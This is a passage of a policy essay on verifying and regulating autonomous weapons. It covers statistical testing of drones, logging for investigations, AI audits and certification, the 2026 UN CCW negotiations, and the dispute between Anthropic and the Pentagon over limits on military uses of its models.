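| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |

After 300 trials without a failure, the army can say that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent, but not that it is zero or even as low as one in a thousand. One failure in the 300 trials would raise that upper limit to about 1.6 per cent.

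A claim needs enough trials that test it directly. If testers show the drone 300 vehicles, only 20 of them ambulances, and it attacks no ambulances, the upper bound on its rate of attacking ambulances is 14 per cent. Repeating nearly the same trial adds little evidence. If testers fly 30 times at each of ten sites, and whether the drone fails depends entirely on the site, they have carried out ten independent trials, not 300, and the upper bound after no failures is 26 per cent.

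A manufacturer can also mislead a buyer by reporting only its best results. A drone with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the maker runs the whole test 14 times, it has roughly an even chance of getting at least one clean run to advertise. Auditors therefore need every result, including those from tests that the maker abandoned.

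Even honest statistics apply only to the conditions that the testers sampled. Trials in summer are weak evidence that a weapon will recognize ambulances covered in snow, and no sample of past battles includes tricks that an enemy has yet to invent. Testers should estimate a failure rate and also try to make the weapon fail. A single failure proves that this kind of failure is possible, but does not show how often it will happen in use.

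### The dispute over "realistic" simulations

Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three levels of jamming make 60 combinations, and testing a weapon 300 times in each would take 18,000 flights. A computer can simulate that many flights in far less time, so an army's confidence in its weapon may depend on how closely the simulator resembles a battlefield.

The December draft called for testing and evaluation that included "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use in operational environments. The chair's August revision dropped the word "realistic". According to the United Nations transcript, Australia and Mexico wanted it back, and Ukraine argued that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Spain would have accepted a simple reference to testing and evaluation. Britain asked whether simulations were always necessary, since an army might establish a weapon's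 performance in other ways.

The delegate from Utrecht University was more concerned that the revision had also removed the word "variable". The delegate warned that without it, an army could satisfy the clause by testing a weapon in a narrow range of environments that did not reflect its real use. Russia's proposal the next day, recorded in another United Nations transcript, restored "realistic" but referred to "expected operational environments". Under that wording, an army could satisfy the clause by testing its drones in a desert where it expected to fight, even if it later sent them over a town.

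A simulation described as realistic can still omit important conditions. If its programmers never included an ambulance with mud over the red cross, none of 10,000 virtual flights will test that case. To find such gaps, testers can repeat some of the simulated flights with a real drone and compare the results. Britain was right that a simulation may be unnecessary for a simple weapon, but real flights alone would rarely cover enough conditions to test a drone that searches varied terrain.

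Stop Killer Robots argued that realistic simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. The campaign is right to warn about complexity, but the main difficulty is choosing test cases that resemble a future war, whether or not the program is deterministic. A deterministic image classifier can still fail on a picture unlike any that testers showed it. The 3/n rule works equally well for a program that behaves randomly, as long as its failure rate stays the same.

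The ICRC considered the testing clauses essential to meaningful human control, because a commander cannot foresee what a weapon will do if nobody has tested it in similar conditions. The chair told states afterwards that the adopted report contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, according to a United Nations transcript. These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

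### What a log has to hold

A weapon's actions are traceable only if its log holds enough detail. To reconstruct the strike on the ambulance, investigators would need at least:

- the original sensor data from before the attack, not just a picture with the software's label on it;
- the exact versions of the software, its trained model and its maps, with anything it had learned since launch;
- the target profile, attack threshold, search area, time limit and cap on attacks, and the names of the people who set them;
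- the scores the software gave the ambulance and the nearby vehicles it did not attack;
- what the operator's screen displayed, what she did, and whether the radio link was working;
- accurate times for all these events.

Investigators can check whether the log is complete by feeding the recorded data into the same version of the software. If the ambulance gets a different score from before, the log is missing something, perhaps a setting or the order in which the images arrived.

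Investigators also need the records of vehicles that the drone left alone. Without these, they would know how many ambulances it hit but not how many it recognised, so they could not calculate its error rate.

A weapon that explodes on its target destroys any log it carries. It can transmit a record before impact, but jamming may block the signal, often in the same missions where no human could intervene. An army can at least store copies of the software, settings and orders on the ground before launch. It can also prioritize sending the last few images and scores, which need far less bandwidth than continuous video.

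Utrecht University's delegate proposed adding to the GGE's report that states should keep enough records, such as operational logs, to "recount and review" how a weapon functioned. An official could turn this wording into a list of files to keep, so it was more useful than the word "traceable", which the group eventually deleted. For civilian systems, the EU's AI Act will require automatic logs when its postponed duties for high-risk systems begin.

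### Certifying a product and certifying a procedure

IEEE 7001, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, offers a way to measure how much an autonomous system reveals about itself. It has separate scales for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. Each runs from 0 to 5. The scale for users works roughly as follows:

| Level | What the user gets |
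|---|---|
| 0 | No information |
| 1 | A description of how the system works, with examples of what to expect |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | On request, an explanation of what the system has just done |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

The separate scales help buyers because a system may be easy for its operator to question but leave an investigator with almost no evidence. The standard does not set the level each system must meet, so the buyer or a regulator has to choose one. It also measures transparency, not performance, so a drone could rate highly for describing its plans in detail and still attack ambulances.

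ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for the organisation rather than the product. A company that wants a certificate must assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks and effects of its systems, carry out internal audits and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor then checks that the company has these procedures and follows them. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate shows that auditors accepted how the company manages AI, but not that any version of Claude would rank military targets correctly.

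Good management makes mistakes less likely, and a product test soon becomes out of date if nobody manages updates. But buyers can easily confuse a certificate covering a company's management system with one covering its product. The French company PIP made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. PIP knew about inspections in advance and hid the silicone before they took place. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the products, although they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules.

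The EU plans to support the AI Act with standards for both kinds of check. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a "harmonised" standard, a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching legal duty. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards on subjects such as accuracy, logging, human oversight and quality management by April 2025. They missed that deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management. The organisations then aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

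The delay helped persuade the EU to postpone the Act's high-risk duties. Companies cannot rely on ISO/IEC 42001 instead in the meantime, because it was not written to match the Act's requirements and following it gives them no presumption of compliance.

### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has allowed employers to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

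The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 60 of 200 men and 21 of 100 women, the rates are 30 and 21 per cent, and the women's "impact ratio" is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it, though anti-discrimination law still applies. The audit also does not have to show that the tool picks people who are good at the job.

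In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not apply to theirs. Under the city's rules, the law generally covers a score that counts more than any other factor in a decision, but not one that counts the same as an interview. Outsiders cannot see how much weight a recruiter gives a score, so they cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

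New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department relied on complaints to find violations, but had received only two in about two years. Three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

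The law failed mainly because employers could decide whether it applied, and officials rarely checked. A public register of every hiring tool, including those employers considered exempt, would have given inspectors a list to start from.

### Who checks, and who pays

Developers know their systems best and can test them cheaply at every stage, so some self-assessment is unavoidable. Under the AI Act, most developers of high-risk systems for uses such as recruitment and credit may assess their own compliance. But a developer has a financial incentive to stop testing when the results look good. An outside auditor may have the same incentive if the developer chooses and pays them.

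The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Software is harder to measure than emissions, but a regulator could assign and pay auditors of AI systems in the same way.

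Auditors can also prompt improvements without a company's permission if its system is open to the public. In one audit, researchers published the errors of three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, reports tests of newer versions. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent, and IBM's from 34.7 to 17.0 per cent. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4 per cent for the same group. The companies might have improved their programs anyway, but the comparison with Amazon suggests that publicity helped.

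### Secrecy and contracts

Nobody can audit a missile that way. Armies have good reasons to keep test results secret, since an enemy who learned that a drone fails to recognise tanks under wet straw would know how to hide its tanks. But the same secrecy can also hide test results showing that a drone attacks ambulances.

One partial solution is a government auditor who has security clearance but does not report to the people buying the weapon. The US Congress created such an office in 1983 to oversee operational tests and report to both the defense secretary and Congress. The office's independence did not stop Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from ordering cuts in May 2025 that removed about half its staff.

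Foreign governments have more reason for doubt, because they cannot question such an office. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who supported a ban on autonomous weapons, proposed that states keep sealed records of each attack for possible inspection. A state would give an international body only a hash of each record, a short code calculated from its contents. The code reveals almost nothing about the contents, but changing the record would produce a different code. If the state had to open the record after a disputed strike, inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered it since the state submitted the code. They could not tell from the code whether the record was accurate, so they would still need to compare it with wreckage, radio recordings or witness accounts.

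An army has the most power over a manufacturer before it signs a contract. According to UNODA's programme for the Geneva talks, a 2026 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) treats procurement as the stage at which armies specify how people will work with a system, conduct legal reviews and check that the system meets requirements. SIPRI examines how governments are changing their purchasing rules to acquire military AI faster, and argues that they should use those changes to put their legal obligations and promises about responsible AI into practice.

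For the drone, a contract could require the maker to disclose every test result, provide logs in a format that investigators can read, and give notice before changing the recognition software. It could let the army reject an update that fails the army's own tests. It could also specify who must keep target data current, a question that the Minab strike raised. These terms matter most to small countries that buy weapons abroad, because they may have no other way to examine the software. Without them, a buyer may have to ask the manufacturer for evidence that its product was at fault.

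## The treaty talks and the limits set by companies

A treaty could hold every state that joins it to the same rule, whereas a purchase contract binds one army and one manufacturer. Governments have discussed such a treaty in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW has separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and many states want a new one on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 those states won a two-year mandate to draft an instrument, which may or may not be binding.

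### Principles without prohibitions

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts. The more formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) first met in 2017. In November 2019, five months after the UN panel published its report, the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. They affirmed that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. They also agreed that states should consider the risk that terrorists might acquire the weapons or hackers might take them over. The principles contain no bans and do not repeat the panel's sentence about life-and-death decisions.

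In 2023 the parties gave the group the more definite task of agreeing on a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The result could therefore become a treaty, a political declaration or a list of good practices. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, later told the parties that the group had spent 30 days in formal meetings on this over three years.

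### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its report in a private session that ran past midnight on Friday 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that keeps a meeting officially on its final day.

The report's main achievement was a working description of an autonomous weapon, which the group had failed to agree on for years. States had disagreed even about the word "lethal". Most wanted to drop it, but China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it because it was in the group's mandate and title, according to SIPRI. The December 2025 draft kept the word but removed most of its effect by counting a weapon as lethal and autonomous even if an army could use it only to damage objects or injure people.

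The description is based on what a weapon can do. Before the group adopted it, the chair read his understanding into the record, according to a United Nations transcript. He said that neither the purpose engineers designed a system for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered but not adopted proposals framed in those terms.

On the usual definition, the drone with three settings is an autonomous weapon only when its crew lets it attack without their approval. On the chair's reading, it seems to be one on every setting, because it can act alone. An army could not then avoid the rules by calling independent attack a backup mode for use under jamming. A drone that can pursue only vehicles an operator has marked would probably fall outside the description.

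A test of capability is also somewhat easier to check than a test of use, because an inspector could examine the drone without knowing how its crew had configured it. Verification would still be a problem, because a software update could add the capability after the inspection.

The description is broad enough to include defensive guns such as Phalanx, but it only determines which weapons the rest of the report covers and does not itself prohibit any. According to a United Nations record of the debate, Nigeria supported it as functional and technologically neutral, and the United States called it flexible and clear.

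For these weapons, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure that their use complies with the law. Italy told the other parties that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly". Indirect control presumably includes a commander's decisions before launch, such as the search area and the types of target. The report therefore does not adopt the panel's rule. Under the report, a machine may still select a person to kill if humans have exercised enough control over the attack to keep it lawful.

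### What the negotiators removed

Earlier drafts contained a good deal more. The table lists the main losses, apart from the four terms on predictability and explanation.

| What earlier drafts contained | What its removal means |
|---|---|
| A duty to take the rules into account in design and development | The report says less about engineers and more about users |
| A call not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law | The report does not address trade in such weapons |
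| Compliance with international law in general | Human rights law loses most of its place in the text |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | An army need only ask whether an attack is lawful |
| A ban on use when people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | States must rely on the general ban on indiscriminate attacks |
| Human authorisation before a weapon significantly changes its mission | Negotiators have to take up the question again |
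| Legal review of modified weapons | Each state decides what its existing duties require |

How far the report narrows the law is somewhat debatable. Human Rights Watch says the text now covers only international humanitarian law. The chair and Brazil used a slightly wider phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict". The International Court of Justice has held that human rights law continues to apply in wartime. A future negotiator could therefore argue that the phrase includes human rights law, but could not use it to regulate a police robot in peacetime.

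The loss of the ban on unpredictable effects is probably the most serious for civilians. The ICRC had told governments in August that the ban put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks. That prohibition still applies regardless of the report, but a clause written for autonomous weapons would have made clear to commanders how it applies to a drone that searches by itself. The ICRC complained afterwards that the report mostly restates general rules when armies need operational guidance.

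Several provisions survived in the report. Norway noted that it contains some basic measures for keeping control, a call to reduce bias and other steps to promote accountability. The report also keeps the rule that responsibility for decisions cannot pass to a machine. None of this is binding, and the group only recommended that the parties endorse it.

### How consensus shapes a text

The 128 parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, and a determined government can keep a sentence out of the text or have it removed.

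According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 3 September that some delegations could not accept the word "shall" in the clause on manufacture and trade, because it sounded like a treaty. He could have written "should", but that might have implied that existing obligations were optional, so he deleted the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiators. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but said they could work with the text.

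Supporters of strong rules can also threaten to block a report. Switzerland warned that day that further deletions could put the whole package in jeopardy. Their threat is less credible because they need a text to build on, while governments content with existing law lose little if the talks fail. Time pressure also helps those governments. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

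The advantage of consensus is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all accepted the report, so none of them can dismiss its statement on control and human judgement as something other countries imposed. Most of them publicly praised the outcome the following week, but their own reservations make their support less significant. Türkiye stated for the record that "must" in the text refers only to each state's existing obligations, and that joining the consensus did not make the rules part of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

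### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and resolutions on autonomous weapons pass easily there. All 193 UN members also sit on its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes on a draft before the full Assembly does.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
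| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

In the first of these votes, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, and China, Israel and Türkiye were among those that abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 resolution.

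These numbers overstate support for a treaty, because the earlier resolutions required little. The 2023 resolution requested a report from the Secretary-General, and the 2024 resolution arranged consultations in New York. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that the 2024 resolution went no further because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed a mandate for negotiations. Officials from 96 countries attended the meeting that followed in May 2025.

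The committee's wording grew firmer as the Geneva group neared its deadline. In 2025, 156 states in committee supported a draft urging the CCW's parties to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The UN General Assembly also recognised in that year's resolution that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances, a cautious version of Arkin's argument. By October 2026 the committee was asking for negotiations, and the ICRC cited the 163 votes as a call to start them.

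Counting the states that say they are ready to negotiate is a stricter measure. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reported that 42 states said so in a joint statement in September 2025. A year later there were 76, including 70 parties to the CCW. Those 70 make up 55 per cent of the parties, which is enough to win a vote but far short of consensus.

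### What the reluctant states say

The governments that resist a treaty give different reasons, and some would be easier to satisfy than others.

Russia has the most settled objection, since it considers existing law sufficient. It also opposes taking the subject outside the CCW. In 2023 its delegate said that the General Assembly resolution was an attempt to undermine the work under the CCW, and in September 2026 Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

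The United States argued in September that the experts needed more time to explain how existing law applies to the weapons and when armies should review modified ones. It proposed a mandate of several years with more sessions each year, subgroups for technical and legal questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Much of this work would be useful for drafting any instrument, but the mandate would also postpone a decision on binding rules while American companies and armed forces develop the weapons.

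**China** supports new rules in principle, provided that states agree on them by consensus within the CCW. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. To fall under the ban, a weapon would have to be lethal, act without human intervention throughout, be impossible to stop once launched, kill indiscriminately and also expand its own abilities in unexpected ways. An army is unlikely to want a weapon that it cannot stop, so a ban that requires all five features would barely restrict China.

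**Israel** called the CCW the most appropriate forum and stressed that the report leaves the nature of any instrument open. It offered to continue the discussion under whatever mandate the parties agreed on.

**Türkiye**, which exports armed drones, said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. It wanted a framework that records where states agree, and did not want the report to limit legitimate research or industry.

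Ukraine has the most urgent military interest because its drones already finish attacks after losing contact with their operators. In the September sessions, its delegates raised practical points, such as how realistic simulations are.

India has moved closer to a middle position. It voted against the 2023 resolution, but in September 2026 it called the elements a strong and balanced foundation and asked for enough time to continue deliberating. It suggested that states use the group to report on how they apply the agreed elements at home.

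### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations on rules to prohibit or limit killing by machines without human control. The campaign groups Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

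Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, according to NPR's *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules*. The United States then proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Negotiators announced a compromise at 4.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The group of experts will have two years to "elaborate" an instrument and will also recommend whether it should be binding.

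Delegations bargained over which verb to use. The conference's Swiss president told reporters that a majority favoured a binding agreement but some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

People who had worked for a treaty disagreed about the outcome. The president said that the parties had agreed to start drawing up an international instrument after more than ten years of discussion. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding treaty was "still open", Anews reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, head of the advocacy group Lex International, said the decision put the problem off for two more years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*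 (2026).

The optimists are right that the task has changed. The new mandate requires the experts to write complete provisions for an instrument, rather than just its elements. But the conference did not settle the question that divides the parties. Any state that opposed a binding treaty in 2026 can refuse one in 2028, and by then it may have many more autonomous weapons to defend. The 2026 deadline that Guterres and the ICRC's president had set for a treaty will pass without one, and Guterres leaves office at the end of the year.

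Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out much of the current killing by drones. NPR reported that the UN attributed 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, but people were still controlling the drones remotely. Rules on autonomy would not have protected those civilians, though the existing ban on attacking civilians should have done so.

### Treaties made elsewhere

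States that lose patience with consensus can negotiate somewhere else, and they have done so twice over weapons that the CCW failed to ban.

In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. That October, Canada invited willing governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months and sign a complete ban. They negotiated it outside the UN, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed in December 1997. After the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, Norway began a similar process in 2007 that produced a treaty in May 2008. CCW talks on weaker rules for the same weapons collapsed in 2011.

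The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The mine ban still changed the behaviour of countries outside it. States destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the yearly number of recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. The United States has used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991.

The record has worsened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they wanted the option of mining their borders against Russia. Governments seem to have kept to the treaty best when they did not expect to need mines.

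Autonomous weapons are a harder subject for such a treaty than mines. Soldiers can count mines and blow them up, and campaigners could show that most people harmed by mines were civilians. An autonomous drone may differ from a permitted one only in its software, and nobody has published a count of the people autonomous drones have killed in error. Armies had also begun to doubt how useful mines were, but they expect autonomy to become more valuable.

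Singapore made the main argument against leaving the CCW, which was that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed outside it. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned that parallel forums would deepen divisions, and India feared competing sets of rules.

The argument for leaving starts from the same facts. If the leading military powers will accept only weak rules, keeping them in the talks means everyone gets weak rules. The General Assembly could also deal with matters outside the CCW's scope. Human Rights Watch (2025) pointed to the use of autonomous weapons in policing, and the NPR report quoted an expert who feared that criminals could buy or build them. States without such weapons could promise not to acquire them and refuse to sell components, and their companies and banks might then avoid the business in other countries too.

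Panama suggested looking at one route between the two, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that favour negotiations could therefore force a conference to meet, but they probably could not force it to adopt a protocol, because it must do so in the same way that states adopted the original convention, by consensus.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is a more promising model. Governments negotiated it under a consensus rule, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at the end. Supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. A text on autonomous weapons could follow the same path if the experts complete one by 2028. The large powers would have helped to write it, even if they then declined to join. But knowing that the text could go to the Assembly, they might resist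 a strong one more fiercely in Geneva.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can limit what customers do with their software without a treaty. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a contract worth up to $200 million. When they renegotiated the terms in early 2026, Anthropic refused to let its software be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", according to Liang's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

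Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the refusal in a statement on 26 February. He said that current AI models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them reliable. His argument about weapons concerns performance, and is closer to Arkin's position than to the UN panel's. On surveillance, Amodei said that the law had not caught up with AI, which can take scattered data that the government may legally buy and assemble it into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

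The Pentagon replied that it had no wish to do either thing, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to a supplier having a say. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on 27 February that Anthropic wanted a veto over the military's operational decisions. President Trump said the same day that he had ordered the whole federal government to stop using the company's products within six months. American forces attacked Iran a day later, reportedly using Claude to help rank targets.

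On 4 March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations. The designation is meant to keep out suppliers who might sabotage or spy on military systems. Officials had also threatened to use a law meant for emergencies to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

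Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California suspended the measures. She found that they seemed intended more to punish the company for its public criticism than to protect security. In August 2026 a judge ruled against the designation.

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and challenges under one of them go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, so a victory in California could not by itself remove the designation under that law. In April the appeals court refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. It thought financial harm to one company weighed less than judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

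No ruling in these cases can settle whether a supplier ought to set limits on weapons, and even if Anthropic wins them all, the Pentagon may still buy from someone else.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that decisions about military force should be made by people accountable to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Missile manufacturers do not choose targets either. If every supplier wrote its own rules, a commander might have to check a dozen contracts before an attack, and a company could change its rules in the middle of a war.

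That argument is strong against a company that reserves the right to judge each operation, but weaker against a limit that both sides can read before they sign, because a government that dislikes the terms can refuse the contract. It can do the same when a manufacturer will not guarantee that a missile works in arctic cold. Anthropic also knows things about Claude's errors that the Pentagon may not, and a supplier that thinks its product is unfit for a use has good reason to say so.

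The distinction becomes harder to keep once the software is in use, because someone has to decide whether a particular drone swarm is "fully autonomous". According to the Washington Post, a Pentagon official asked whether Claude could help stop a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and claimed that Amodei had suggested calling the company to work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to allow missile defence. Whichever account is right, a contract with such a limit needs a clear definition and a way to settle disputes that does not depend on a phone call in an emergency.

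Anthropic's limit was also narrow. It did not stop Claude from helping to choose targets, as long as a human approved them. In the known cases of AI-assisted targeting, most of what went wrong happened under human approval, so the limit would not have prevented it.

### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon late on 27 February, hours after Trump's order. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. It also bars using them to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

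The second half of that clause largely determines how strict the limit is, because it ties the limit to Pentagon policy. That policy calls for appropriate levels of human judgement, but it lets senior officials approve weapons that select their own targets. If they approve one, the clause appears to permit OpenAI's models in it, and if the Pentagon loosens its policy, the limit loosens too. OpenAI argued that its practical safeguards mattered more. It would run the models on its own cloud servers, not inside weapons, and its employees with security clearances would stay involved. After criticism, it added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

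Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted any lawful use of its AI on classified networks. Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April 2026. Its agreement reportedly included a statement that its AI was not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations, which leaves it little power to hold the Pentagon to that intention.

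Company limits can also disappear quickly. In 2018, after its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its work on Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced the targeting system used in Iran. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. Customers can reward a company for keeping its limits, and according to Liang, Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision. But a rival willing to accept the work can replace any single supplier.

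The phrase "any lawful use" also links these contracts to the talks in Geneva. No treaty currently bans autonomous weapons as such, so the phrase allows them if the Pentagon follows existing law and its own policy. If the United States joined a treaty that banned some of these weapons, every contract with that phrase would exclude them too, without any company having to refuse. Armies that download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers have no supplier that could refuse them.
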